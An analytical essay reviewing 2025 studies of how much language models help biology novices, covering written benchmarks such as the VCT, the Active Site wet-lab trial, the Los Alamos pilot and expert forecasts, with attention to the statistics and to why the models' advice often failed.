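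Another 47 people, with technical backgrounds and some Python experience, attempted the longer tasks, usually one each. The researchers randomly assigned them to use models or only the internet.

The study defined novices as people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments, and relied on participants' self-reported backgrounds. At least one internet-only participant seems to have had some experience, since they reported drawing on "past wet lab work" for a LAB-Bench question.

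Participants in the model condition could use o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, several other models and, after its release, Claude Opus 4. Once an hour, they could also use Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report. Participants in the internet condition used Google's "Web" tab to avoid model-written summaries.

The researchers could not rule out secret use of a model, but most of the people answering the question sets were hourly staff with no bonus for good scores, so they had little reason to cheat. They also had little reason to persist, and anyone who had made no progress since the last half-hourly checkpoint could stop. Everyone knew whether they had been assigned a model. If people gave up sooner when they had no model, the study overstates uplift.

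### The scores

| Problems | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | 43.8% (o3, all 322 questions) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% (average) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Lower than with models | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% (best) |
| LAB-Bench | Lower than with models | 42.2% | – | 60.5% (best) |
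| Humanity's Last Exam | Lower than with models | 27.8% | – | 21.1% (best) |
| Coding task with the largest gap | 16.7% | 77.8% | – | – |
| Long virology task | 58.2% | 53.4% | – | – |

The VCT's all-or-nothing scoring makes the improvement from 5.1% to 27.7% look larger than it was. Assuming, as before, that each question has five independent statements, novices went from judging about 55% of statements correctly to about 77%. That is still a big gain, from little better than guessing to roughly the experts' level. Novices with models also wrongly picked or missed fewer statements at every checkpoint.

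It is doubtful that novices with a model really surpassed the virologists. The novices could spend 90 minutes on a question, while the experts had at most 30. The sample was also small, with 60 VCT questions and two participants listed for each. Even if that means two in each condition, the 27.7% comes from about 120 answers and has a margin of error of about eight points either way, which is larger than the lead of less than six points over the experts. The gap between the two groups of novices is nearly 23 points, which is far too large to be luck.

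On the molecular biology test, the closest to routine laboratory work, the experts scored about seven points higher than the novices with models, though this difference could also be due to chance. The best model working alone scored nearly twice as high as the novices with models.

The best model scored about 18 points higher on LAB-Bench than the novices with models. The study used only 28 LAB-Bench questions, and the benchmark covers other subjects, such as reading figures and searching databases, so few of the 28 can have been about repairing a protocol. A few participants also found LAB-Bench questions posted online in full. The researchers asked them not to look at the answers and trusted them to comply.

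Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, is the only set in the table on which novices with models clearly outscored the best model alone. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that going back and forth with a model is especially valuable on open-ended problems. But the set had 18 questions, so the 27.8% score corresponds to five right answers, and one fewer would have lowered it to 22%. The researchers also stopped collecting data on this set early because participants had found some of the questions online.

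### What the figure of 4.16 means

The study's summary states that novices with models were "4.16 times more accurate" than those without. A reader would naturally multiply a starting rate of 5% by 4.16 and get 21%. However, 4.16 is an odds ratio, which multiplies the odds of a right answer and not the probability. If p is the probability, then

odds = p / (1 − p)

A probability of 5% is equivalent to odds of 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives 0.219, which is a probability of 0.219/1.219, or about 18%. Zhang and colleagues estimate a rise from approximately 5% to over 17%, which agrees with this result, allowing for rounding. Novices with models were therefore about three and a half times as likely to answer correctly.

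The confidence interval for the odds ratio is 2.63 to 6.87, so a 5% baseline would rise to between about 12% and about 27%.

The difference between the two readings is much larger on easier problems. The same odds ratio of 4.16 would raise a person's score from 40% to about 73%, which is less than double, whereas multiplying 40% by 4.16 would give an impossible 166%.

*Novice Uplift?*, a blog post about the study, objects that the multiplier hides how low the absolute scores are. A person who is right 17% of the time is not competent in any ordinary sense, but the virologists scored only 22% on the VCT in their own specialities, so a low score on these tests is weak evidence of incompetence. Comparing novices with experts is more informative than either the multiplier or the percentage.

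### The task on which models did not help

In the long virology task, participants spent up to 13 hours on a six-part design exercise. Those with only the internet averaged 58.2% and those with models averaged 53.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Everyone received the key published paper at the start and had two hours to study it. Zhang and colleagues think this made the task an exercise in interpreting a paper rather than searching for literature.

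If they are right, much of the advantage on the other problems may come from finding the right text. Some evidence supports this. People from the same technical group gained a great deal from models on two of the three coding tasks, so their background does not explain the result. On the third, nobody in either group scored. One internet-only participant wrote that the virology task was more manageable without a model than information-heavy tasks had been, because there was little to look up or summarise. When the researchers gave the task to models alone, without the paper, the models consistently found suitable literature.

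But nobody varied whether people received the paper, and the task also differed from the others in length and marking. Only about 15 people took it. If individual scores typically varied by 20 points, groups of seven and eight could differ by about 20 points in either direction by chance, so the study could easily have missed a worthwhile gain. The groups tied on the first part of the task, the model users did better on the fourth, and the internet users did better on the second, third and fifth.

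The task had other flaws, which affect the inference in different ways:

- The researchers accidentally left a required section out of the participants' instructions. It accounted for three of the ten marking criteria on the last part, so they marked people on the other seven. Both groups had the same instructions, so this cannot explain why they tied. It does make their scores hard to compare with those of models working alone.
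- Two of the four models tested alone refused most or all of the prompts. If models often refused the participants too, the tie may be due to safeguards and have little to do with the paper.
- The models did not have the paper unless a participant supplied it. Someone who asked for help without doing so could have received advice that did not fit the paper in front of them.

A better test would give half of each group the paper. If the models' advantage came from finding the text, it should shrink only among people given the paper.

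Readers also need to understand the text they find. An internet-only participant on another set complained that the available sources were "far too complex for me to understand" and thought a model could have simplified them. On the virology task, two hours of study may have been enough for people with technical training, while an English graduate might have needed the paper explained line by line. So the exception is compatible with models supplying the right source and an explanation at the reader's level, which web search doesn't, and a model can do both from written material alone.

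### Why novices did worse than the models they used

A novice who pasted every VCT question into o3 and copied the reply should have scored about 44%. The participants scored 27.7%, so their own input seems to have lowered their score by about 16 points.

That overstates the loss, because the novices did not always use o3. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 37.6% on the full VCT, received about a third of all messages in the study, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet has scored 31%. Novices who copied their answers from a mix of these models would have scored between 31% and 44%. They probably still did worse than they would have by copying, but perhaps not by much on this test. On the molecular biology questions, they scored about 24 points below the best model, a gap that is harder to explain by the choice of model.

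The novices' notes suggest how they lost points. One person asked a model to write out a procedure and then ticked the answer choices that appeared in it. This method misses any correct statement the model didn't mention, and a single omission forfeits all credit for the question, though it is a reasonable way to study. The models working alone had instructions to identify every correct statement.

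Another participant found that Claude and Gemini disagreed about whether water was suitable for a particular step, and consulted outside sources to settle it. About 52% of the study's records of model users show uncertainty about which model to believe, and about 83% show an attempt to check a model's output. These participants answered about one VCT question in twenty correctly from the web, so their checks could easily replace a right answer with a wrong one.

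Zhang and colleagues report that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, and conclude that novices relied on them too little. That is probably true on these tests, but deferring more is poor general advice, because it doesn't help a student who hasn't told the model the result of her control tube.

The novices could not reliably tell when they were right. Among those who declared themselves 100% confident, model users averaged about 45% and internet users about 35%. The models therefore improved people's judgement of their own answers somewhat, but they also made people surer of themselves in general. This partly supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's warning that beginners cannot judge the advice they get. It also supports the reply that they are no better at judging what they find online.

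### What they used the models for

Novices mainly used models to look things up, which they did in 93.5% of the records. They asked for a direct answer in 80.5% and for an explanation in 76.6%. These percentages are less reliable than they look, because another language model assigned the labels by reading participants' notes. The published figures also fit a total of 77 records, although only 57 people took part, so some people must be counted more than once.

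In the study, 89.6% of the records contained no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards. Scale AI states this as nearly 90% of participants reporting no meaningful barriers, but the figure would also include any participant who met a refusal and did not write about it, or whose questions were too ordinary to trigger one.

When Zhang and colleagues asked which kind of help had been most useful, explanations of concepts accounted for 35% of responses, finding information for 25%, and detecting errors for only 12%. But they suspect that correcting errors did more to raise scores, because they estimate that models increased the share of responses in which a participant fixed a serious mistake by 37 percentage points.

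The estimated increase in serious corrections with models would be interesting if it held up, since troubleshooting is largely finding errors. However, the confidence interval runs from about 6 to 67 points. The unadjusted records show a much smaller difference, with serious corrections in 16.9% of cases with models and 10.3% without, although the researchers caution against comparing those figures directly. The mistakes were also in participants' own answers and plans, and nobody had a failed experiment to troubleshoot.

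The change in scores over a session is better evidence that conversation helped. On several question sets, including the one on human pathogens, novices with models kept improving as they worked, while those with only the internet scored about the same throughout. Novices who merely copied the model's first reply would not have improved in this way. Current models score much higher on the VCT than the 2025 models these novices used, so the same people might do better today, provided they did not reject the models' better answers.

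### Written problems and the bench

The participants in this study did no laboratory work. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, compares the study with the laboratory trial, in which only about 5% of each group completed the full workflow. It concludes that models are removing the "cognitive bottlenecks" in biology faster than the physical ones.

When an expert has already described the problem, the novice is spared some of the thinking as well as the manual work, so that distinction between the two studies is only partly right.

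## What novices gain from a model at the laboratory bench

In the summer of 2025, the research non-profit Active Site ran a trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to test how much models help beginners who have to find and describe problems themselves and then fix them by hand. It is the largest published comparison of beginners working at the bench with and without models.

### How the trial worked

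The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August, in 39 four-hour sessions. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and about half studied biology or a related subject. The trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Participants averaged just under 5 on a survey of laboratory experience scored from 0 to 30.

Everyone took safety training and a four-hour course on using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to use models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

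The first group could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind and switch between them. The models available at the start included o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the study ended. The models ran without the separate filters that companies use to block dangerous biology questions, so refusals probably explain little of the result.

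The internet group could use search engines, scientific papers, textbooks and videos. The researchers blocked AI tools, including the summaries that appear above search results. Four of the 76 participants admitted to occasionally using AI anyway, but leaving them out changed none of the conclusions.

People in both groups could read forums but could not post on them, or email or message anyone for advice, so only those with a model could ask questions. Outside a trial, a beginner without a model could describe a failed experiment on a forum and might get a useful reply. The comparison therefore slightly favours the models.

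Participants had five tasks, beginning with accurate pipetting. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive in culture, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The other task was measuring the amount of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, in a sample. Together the core tasks stand in for work that someone could misuse, but the researchers chose low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate, so that participants could not use what they made in one task for the next.

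Participants got a goal and a fully equipped laboratory, but no protocol or teaching. They had to work out which materials to request from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt a task as often as they liked and work on several at once, but they had to succeed at cell culture before starting on the virus.

Participants knew whether they had a model, but the scientists who judged the results did not know which participants had one. Two coordinators collected the samples under code numbers and mixed the two groups' samples together before anyone assessed them. The researchers registered their main outcome before the trial began. They later lowered the pass mark for one core task because they had supplied too little of a material, but they did so before they learned who was in which group, so they could not have chosen the new mark to favour either group.

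### What the two groups achieved

| Task | Internet only | Models and internet | Ratio of success rates (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
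| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

The group with models did very slightly worse on the main outcome, which was completing all three core tasks. It did better on four of the five individual tasks. None of these differences, including the one on the main outcome, was statistically significant.

Cell culture came closest to statistical significance, with P = 0.059. The researchers had registered in advance that they would use a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit from models. The more common two-sided test would give roughly 0.1. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the gap was wider, at 79.7% with a model against 62.5% without, and the one-sided test reached significance (P = 0.025).

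I read the second result as only encouraging, because the researchers tested four tasks separately after pipetting and didn't adjust for multiple tests. If models made no difference to any of the four tasks and the tests were independent, at least one would still pass the usual significance threshold about 19% of the time.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that people with models also succeeded at cell culture sooner than the internet group, by about six days on average (95% confidence interval 1 to 11 days). This average counts people who never succeeded as if they had taken the whole trial, so part of the difference comes from the model group's higher success rate rather than faster work. The medians are easier to interpret, with half of the model group having succeeded by day 31 and half of the internet group by day 45.

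People with models also needed fewer attempts at pipetting, with a median of five against eight for those without. Reading text probably did not improve their manual skill, but the task was to prepare a series of dilutions, which also takes arithmetic and planning. The scores do not measure manual skill separately from these.

The researchers also broke the last four tasks into smaller steps and counted how many people reached each one. The model group was ahead on 21 of the 22 steps (Active Site's own summary gives 16 of 17). These steps are not independent evidence, because anyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has already passed the first three, so a small early lead carries over to later steps. Many early steps also measure only whether someone started a task or requested materials. The lead still suggests that models helped people get started, which matters if beginners often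 give up before they begin.

### Combining the five tasks

Because so few people finished, the researchers added an analysis that used all five tasks at once. They fitted a statistical model in which each participant has a skill level, each task has a difficulty, and the benefit of having a language model varies between tasks around a common average. Results from the other tasks therefore help estimate the benefit on a task with few successes.

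The estimated increase in the success rate was 1.42-fold for a typical new task of the same kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) and 1.32-fold for the core sequence (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35). If the second estimate is right, models would raise completion of the core sequence from 6.6% to a little under 9%.

The analysis puts the probability that models help with a typical task at about 86%. This is a reasonable summary of the trial, but it depends on treating the five tasks as related. Most participants passed pipetting and cell culture, so those two tasks supply most of the information, and they influence the estimates for the tasks that few people passed. The researchers also devised the analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had registered in advance.

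### What nine completions can show

The comparison on the main outcome rests on nine people. If two more participants with models had finished, that group would have been ahead.

The trial found no significant difference in completion of the core sequence, but its results are compatible with a large effect in either direction. The confidence interval includes a ratio of 0.24, at which models would cut completion by three quarters, and a ratio of 2.62, at which they would more than double it. The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It would have missed even a tripling of the odds, which would raise the rate to about 17%, about a quarter of the time.

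The researchers expected the tasks to be much easier than they were. They predicted that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish, and 150 people would have been enough to detect that gap.

Still, the trial ruled out the rise in completion of more than 20 percentage points that the researchers had planned for, at least for beginners like these with mid-2025 models and eight weeks to work. The interval for the effect of models on completion runs from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 7.

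Success was also concentrated in a few people. If success at one core task were unrelated to success at another, only 2% to 3% of each group should have finished. The actual rates were about two to three times as high, presumably because the same able participants succeeded repeatedly. On cell culture, people who scored one standard deviation higher on a reasoning test had nearly twice the odds of success, about the same increase as having a model appeared to give. With so few finishers, the main result depends heavily on which group the most able people happened to be in.

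The participants were not typical of the public either. Those who took the reasoning test averaged about 115, against a general average of 100. All participants also worked in a stocked laboratory, so they did not have to buy materials or set up equipment. A beginner working alone would have to do both, and the trial cannot show whether a model would help with that.

One of the researchers, writing for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, adds that such trials may underestimate models. Participants may be slow to learn to use them well, and outsiders may take months to build tools that make them more useful. He notes that 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped with troubleshooting. The true share may be lower, because the researchers could not count images uploaded to Claude.

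People who used models more did not do clearly better at cell culture, nor did those who uploaded more images. This is weak evidence that better use would not have helped, because the estimates are imprecise and people whose experiments keep failing have more questions to ask the model.

### What forecasters expected

While the trial was under way, Active Site asked the Forecasting Research Institute to collect predictions of its outcome. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report surveying 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions).

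| | Internet only | Models and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Four of the 77 people in the model group finished, so the true completion rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 13%. Chance therefore cannot explain the gap between this result and the forecast of 27%.

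The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate. They expected models to raise the success rate by a third, whereas the superforecasters expected it to double. Their larger mistake was to think beginners without a model were four or five times as likely to finish as they turned out to be. Experienced people may forget how much they had to learn, like the former weapons scientists whom Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed. But there were only 17 virologists, so the difference between them and the other forecasters could be partly luck.

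Three months later, 65 of the forecasters, who had now seen the result, answered a second survey in which Parry and colleagues asked again how likely a very large disease outbreak of human origin was in 2028. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. That seems about right, because the trial made a large effect less likely but did not rule out a modest one.

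### Cell culture without a mentor

More than half of the internet group managed cell culture with no mentor and no model. Cell culture requires careful handling to keep out contamination and the ability to judge whether cells are healthy, and biologists usually learn it from someone who already does it well.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes the internet group's success rate in cell culture as much higher than anticipated. The researchers' planning figures don't quite fit that description, as they had assumed that 53% of this group would succeed, almost exactly what happened. The models' effect on cell culture was more surprising. The researchers had assumed that models would add only 5 percentage points there and more than 20 on each of the other core tasks, but the largest apparent gain, nearly 14 points, was in cell culture.

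The result counts against the claim that people can learn such work only from an expert at their side, but it is less of a problem for Olvera's account of learning through repeated failure. The participants could try again as often as they needed to, and the staff measured each sample they submitted, so they could find out whether their cells were alive. Many succeeded after several failed attempts. A beginner with few materials and no way to measure the outcome might learn much more slowly.

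It also fits quite well with Jia and colleagues' estimate that learning to run a whole protocol takes weeks to months. Half of the internet group took more than six weeks over cell culture, although they were also working on other tasks.

Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource more often than any single model, as one would expect if much of the missing know-how is easier to show than to describe. But the survey counted each model separately, and the model group could choose from three companies' products, so their votes may have been split while all the votes for video went to YouTube. The finding does show that people who had models still wanted to watch someone do the work.

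Between the second week and the eighth, people without models became more convinced that models would have helped them, while people with models became less convinced that models were helping. Both groups reported similar frustration and effort, so the model users were probably not just tired of the exercise. Their disappointment may have been justified, since Rodriguez and colleagues often found wrong advice in the transcripts.

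### The Los Alamos pilot

The results of a smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, in New Mexico, at first seemed more favourable to the model. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five used the internet and OpenAI's o1, and five used only the internet. All ten tried to get harmless laboratory bacteria to make a protein related to insulin, a routine exercise that takes about three days.

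On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 completed all three days, compared with one of the five without it. If o1 made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in its favour about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, the totals were four with o1 and three without. A laboratory test, the most objective measure, then confirmed that three people with o1 and two without had made the protein.

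The staff also helped anyone who got stuck, in some cases by suggesting how to word a question to o1. This made sense in a pilot, where they wanted to see people attempt every stage. But both groups therefore had help from an expert, which is what a model is supposed to replace. Romero-Severson and colleagues say only that their results are consistent with uplift. Los Alamos National Laboratory was less careful the previous July, when it stated in an announcement, *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), that the findings show ways AI can improve novices' skills.

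The most useful observations came from an earlier version of the experiment. OpenAI had suggested that a novice could show her equipment to GPT-4o through a camera and ask questions aloud instead of describing the problem in writing. If this worked, it would remove one of a model's main disadvantages compared with a colleague.

The volunteers found the voice and video distracting and went back to text. They also kept getting instructions from the model to press a red button on machines that had none. The researchers switched to o1, which seemed to solve that problem, though people complained that its long answers slowed them down. According to the commentary *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a mistake stated confidently in a laboratory can waste hours and tempt people to improvise unsafely. These were early tools, and newer ones may recognise equipment better.

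Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies should not aim for statistical significance. They argue that people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and that researchers learn more by recording exactly where participants go wrong. They are right that watching people is valuable, since no test score would have revealed the red buttons. But differences between people are a reason to recruit more participants, because one unusually capable volunteer in a group of five can change the success rate by 20 percentage points.

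They also recommend choosing a task that almost nobody can complete without a model, so that any success with one stands out. The risk, as Active Site's trial shows, is that hardly anyone in either group finishes, and the main outcome then provides very little information. The trial's most informative task was cell culture, which about half of the internet group could do.

### Trials with newer models

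Anthropic ran a third bench study and in 2025 reported no evidence of uplift, according to a table of uplift research in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The study had only eight participants, so it could have missed even a large benefit.

Searches up to October 2026 found no bench trial with models from 2026, although a developer may have described one in a release report. The best evidence about beginners in a laboratory is therefore more than a year old, and models have since improved a great deal on written tests.

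Trials like Active Site's are slow as well as expensive. METR puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million it gives for LAB-Bench, but the trial took a team of four more than a year. Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and deciding whether to release it. The METR post proposes running large trials about twice a year, separately from any release, to check whether the quicker written tests can be trusted.

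Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters what a repeat with 2026 models would find. The median prediction was that 7% of people with models would complete the core tasks, rising to 11% by 2030. Half of the forecasters put the 2026 figure between 6% and 7.5%. That range is much too narrow, because a difference of two or three people could easily move the result to 3% or 10%, even in a repeat with the same 2025 models.

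## Whether wrong advice or missing hand skill held the novices back

Whether newer models would help beginners more depends on why the 2025 models helped so little. In the trial, more than nine in ten people in each group failed to finish the core tasks, and having a model made no clear difference. These two results may have different causes. For example, the handwork may have been too difficult for nearly everyone, and bad advice may have kept the models from helping with the parts that people could have managed.

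| Explanation | What the 2025 trial should show | What better models should change |
|---|---|---|
| Hands lacked skill | People fail with a correct plan in front of them, and models help least with handwork | Very little |
| Models gave wrong advice | People carry out plans that could not have worked | A lot, on the steps where the advice was wrong |
| Novices asked poorly or missed errors | Practised users get more out of the same model | Something, if newer models cope better with vague questions |
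| The trial was too small | Modest gains on many tasks, few of them significant | Nothing, since a larger trial of the 2025 models would already show a gain |

Lack of time may partly explain why so few participants finished, which in turn can explain why the trial found no significant benefit. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could start on the virus, and half of the model group had not done so by day 31 of the 58-day trial. Someone who succeeded at cell culture only in the last two weeks could fail the next task even with enough skill and good advice.

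### What participants wrote in their notebooks

The best evidence on wrong advice comes from the DNA assembly task. Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, reconstructed what participants did from the trial's records, the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with models. The researchers began with a step that needs no handwork, in which participants had to choose the right pieces from a set of 17 and decide how to join them. They picked this step because everything afterwards depended on it, they expected models to get it right if given enough information, and the notebooks made the outcome fairly easy to check.

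On the trial's original count, hand skill looked like the obstacle. Sixty people in the model group requested materials and 56 of them requested the correct ones, but only 12 produced both of the required DNA products. That count was too generous. Many people had ordered several pieces, and the trial credited them if the right ones were somewhere in the order. Rodriguez and colleagues looked instead at what each person used in their last attempt:

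| Outcome for the 77 people with models | People |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong pieces | 27 |
| Used the right pieces but the wrong method | 4 |
| Had a workable plan but did not succeed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 60 novices who requested materials, 31 ended with a plan that could not have worked, however carefully they carried it out. Among the 29 with a workable plan, 41% succeeded, about twice the 21% success rate based on the original count.

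Rodriguez and colleagues say the success rate for the handwork "could be as high as" 41%. They are right to be cautious, because the people who found a workable plan were probably more capable than the rest and might also have done better at the bench. Nobody knows how many of the other 31 would have made a mistake at the bench if their plans had been right.

Counting only the last attempt can also hide the original cause of failure. A novice might choose the right pieces, spoil the reaction through poor technique, blame the plan and switch to the wrong pieces. The notebook would then show a bad plan, even though poor technique caused the first failure. A good adviser might have prevented this troubleshooting mistake, but it is different from receiving a wrong plan at the start.

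A wrong plan in a notebook also does not prove that a model recommended it, since the participant could have misread or ignored good advice. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that models frequently gave incorrect recommendations in the conversations, so bad advice is a likely cause in many cases. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the trial's own paper, had already reported that models often produced wrong DNA sequences and named the wrong reagents. Joe Torres, one of the trial's researchers, told Hindustan Times that models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

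The researchers chose the models partly because they scored well on ProtocolQA, the VCT and a benchmark of DNA assembly problems. In the trial, people with models sent their first request for materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates.

### How much the wrong plans cost

As a rough estimate, if the 31 people with unworkable plans had received good ones for this one step and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 13 more would have assembled the DNA. That would bring the model group to 25 of 77, or 32%, compared with 18% in the internet group. If they had succeeded at only half the 41% rate, the model group's total would be about 18 people, or 23%.

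The effect on the full set of core tasks would be smaller. Four of the 12 people who assembled the DNA also completed the other two core tasks. If a third of the extra 13 had done the same, completion in the model group would have risen from 5% to about 11%. That would be a real benefit, but a trial of this size would probably not have detected it.

But the internet group, which had no model to mislead it, assembled DNA about as often as the model group. If the models' advice had been much worse than what people could work out for themselves, the model group should have fallen well behind. It seems more likely that both groups often chose the wrong pieces and that the models' advice didn't prevent that mistake. Checking this would require counting the internet group's last attempts in the same way.

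### Where models seemed to help

The trial found the largest apparent gain from using models in cell culture, which depends on clean handling and a trained eye, and a slight loss in assembling DNA, where part of the work is on a screen. If missing hand skill was the main limit on what models could do, they should have helped least with cell culture and most with assembling DNA.

The researchers' reading of the conversations suggests that participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture because it is a standard procedure that many laboratories have described. For DNA assembly, the models had to analyse particular sequences and recommend particular pieces, and they often got this wrong. This fits the wrong-advice explanation better than the hand-skill one, although chance could also produce a difference of this size between the two tasks.

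Some participants also showed that they had enough manual skill. In the model group, 22 people made at least one of the two DNA products to an acceptable standard, but only 12 made both without errors. The figures for the internet group were 18 and 14. Making one product requires doing the handwork correctly at least once, so a complete lack of skill cannot explain why ten people in the model group met only the lower standard. The comparison is not exact, because the standard for a single product, unlike the one for full success, allowed a few errors in the DNA sequence.

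Most participants learned basic pipetting quickly. Half of the model group had passed the pipetting test by about the second day and half of the internet group by about the third, which is in line with Jia and colleagues' estimate that such techniques take days to learn. But so many people failed at first that the researchers raised the error allowed for moving on to other tasks from 5% to 10%, and about a fifth of participants never met the 5% limit in eight weeks.

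Missing hand skill may still be part of the explanation, because more than half of the people with a workable plan for the DNA failed (17 of 29). Their failures could have come from clumsy technique, bad advice about the later steps or lack of time, and the totals do not separate these causes.

### Whether people used the models badly

The model group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, so most people did not neglect the tool. The text each person exchanged with models ranged from almost none to 1.4 million tokens (the short pieces of words that models process). About 40% never uploaded an image, though this count excludes Claude, which accounted for about a quarter of all use.

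Neither more images nor heavier use of the models clearly predicted success at cell culture, but both estimates are imprecise. The odds of success changed by a factor of 0.95 for each standard deviation more images (confidence interval 0.59 to 1.52) and by a factor of 1.39 for heavier use of the models in general (0.71 to 2.73). Heavy use could therefore have doubled a person's odds or reduced them.

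People who reported more experience with language models before the trial did not gain more from having one either, and if anything the estimate was that they gained less. This is some evidence that practised users would not have got much better results, but self-reported experience is a crude measure. Someone may use a chatbot every day to write emails and still not know to include the control result when asking about a failed experiment.

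All of these comparisons concern cell culture, because too few people succeeded at the other tasks to analyse them. This is a limitation, since the models' instructions worked best for cell culture. A habit of checking answers or asking a model to explain them might have made more difference in assembling DNA, where the first answer was often wrong.

Beginners also had to write their own questions, without the expert descriptions that the VCT supplies, so the effects of poor questions are hard to separate from those of wrong advice. A model might give the right pieces of DNA to someone who pastes in every sequence and states the goal clearly, but the wrong ones to someone who describes the task from memory. The fault in the second case lies partly with the question and partly with the model, which answered without requesting the missing information. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the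 2025 models handled low-quality prompts much worse than 2026 models do. According to METR, such a trial measures both what the model can do and how well people can use it.

The model users' confidence fell between the second week and the eighth, but this does not show whether wrong advice or missing hand skill held them back. They could have lost faith in the models because the answers were wrong, because they could not carry out correct instructions, or because the answers never seemed to address their questions. Any of these explanations fits the drop better than the view that the models helped a good deal and the trial was too small to show it.

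### What better answers from newer models can show

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes the team found in the 2025 conversations, and conclude that future trials could find greater uplift. Their conclusion should hold if wrong advice was an important limit on the novices, at least for the steps where the advice was wrong.

Findings about models' weaknesses tend to go out of date. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited claims on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They classed 44% of the claims as expired, meaning a fifth or less of the original effect remained, and another 34% as weakened. Most of the expired claims described things that models used to get wrong. In 2023, for example, 55% of the references ChatGPT supplied for short literature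 reviews were fake, but recent models rarely invent references when given the same prompts.

Queen and Zou list invented facts in specialised subjects among the problems that have weakened rather than expired. Of their categories, this is the closest to a wrong recommendation about an unusual piece of DNA. Newer models should mislead beginners less often, but beginners still have to recognise wrong advice when they get it.

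Giving an old question to a new model can show that it avoids a particular mistake, but not that the experiment would have succeeded. In a conversation from 2025, the person's questions depended partly on the old model's previous answers. A different first answer would have changed the work at the bench and the next question. The test cannot show how the rest of that conversation would have gone, or what new mistakes the person might have encountered.

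Testing a newer model only on questions that an older one got wrong can also exaggerate the improvement. Suppose two models each get 30% of questions wrong, but on different questions. The second model will do much better on the first model's mistakes, even though the two are equally good overall. A fair test would also include questions that the older model answered correctly, to see whether the newer one gets any of them wrong.

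Then the person has to accept the answer and act on it. Zhang and colleagues' novices scored well below the best models they could use, even on written questions where copying the model's answer would have been enough. In a laboratory they would also have to carry out the advice, and 17 people in the trial had a workable plan but failed to make the required DNA.

The step Rodriguez and colleagues chose is also one where a model is most likely to succeed, because the sequences are text and the answer does not depend on anything in the room. A newer model's success at that step is weak evidence that it can recognize from a beginner's description that her incubator is too warm. Models may have improved at that too, but showing this would take separate evidence.

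On balance, the reanalysis strengthens the case that wrong advice held the novices back, and weakens the view that the trial revealed a barrier of hand skill that no model could affect. It gives good reason to expect that people with 2026 models would choose the right DNA more often. A gain in completing all the core tasks is much less certain, because they would still have to do the handwork and finish the remaining tasks within eight weeks.

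### A trial that could separate the explanations

Repeating the trial with newer models would be useful, but it would not separate the effects of advice and hand skill. If success rose, better advice would be the likely reason, though the participants might also have become more used to working with models. If it did not rise, the cause could be either advice that was still poor or a lack of hand skill. A better design would vary the two separately.

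The task could be the PCR on stool samples from the earlier example, which is routine and harmless. The researchers would randomly assign beginners to one of four sources of advice: the internet alone, an older model, a current model, or a written plan that experts had already tested on the same samples. Companies withdraw their old models, so the older one would probably need to be an open-weight model from 2025. The group using the tested plan would show how far beginners can get with instructions that are known to work.

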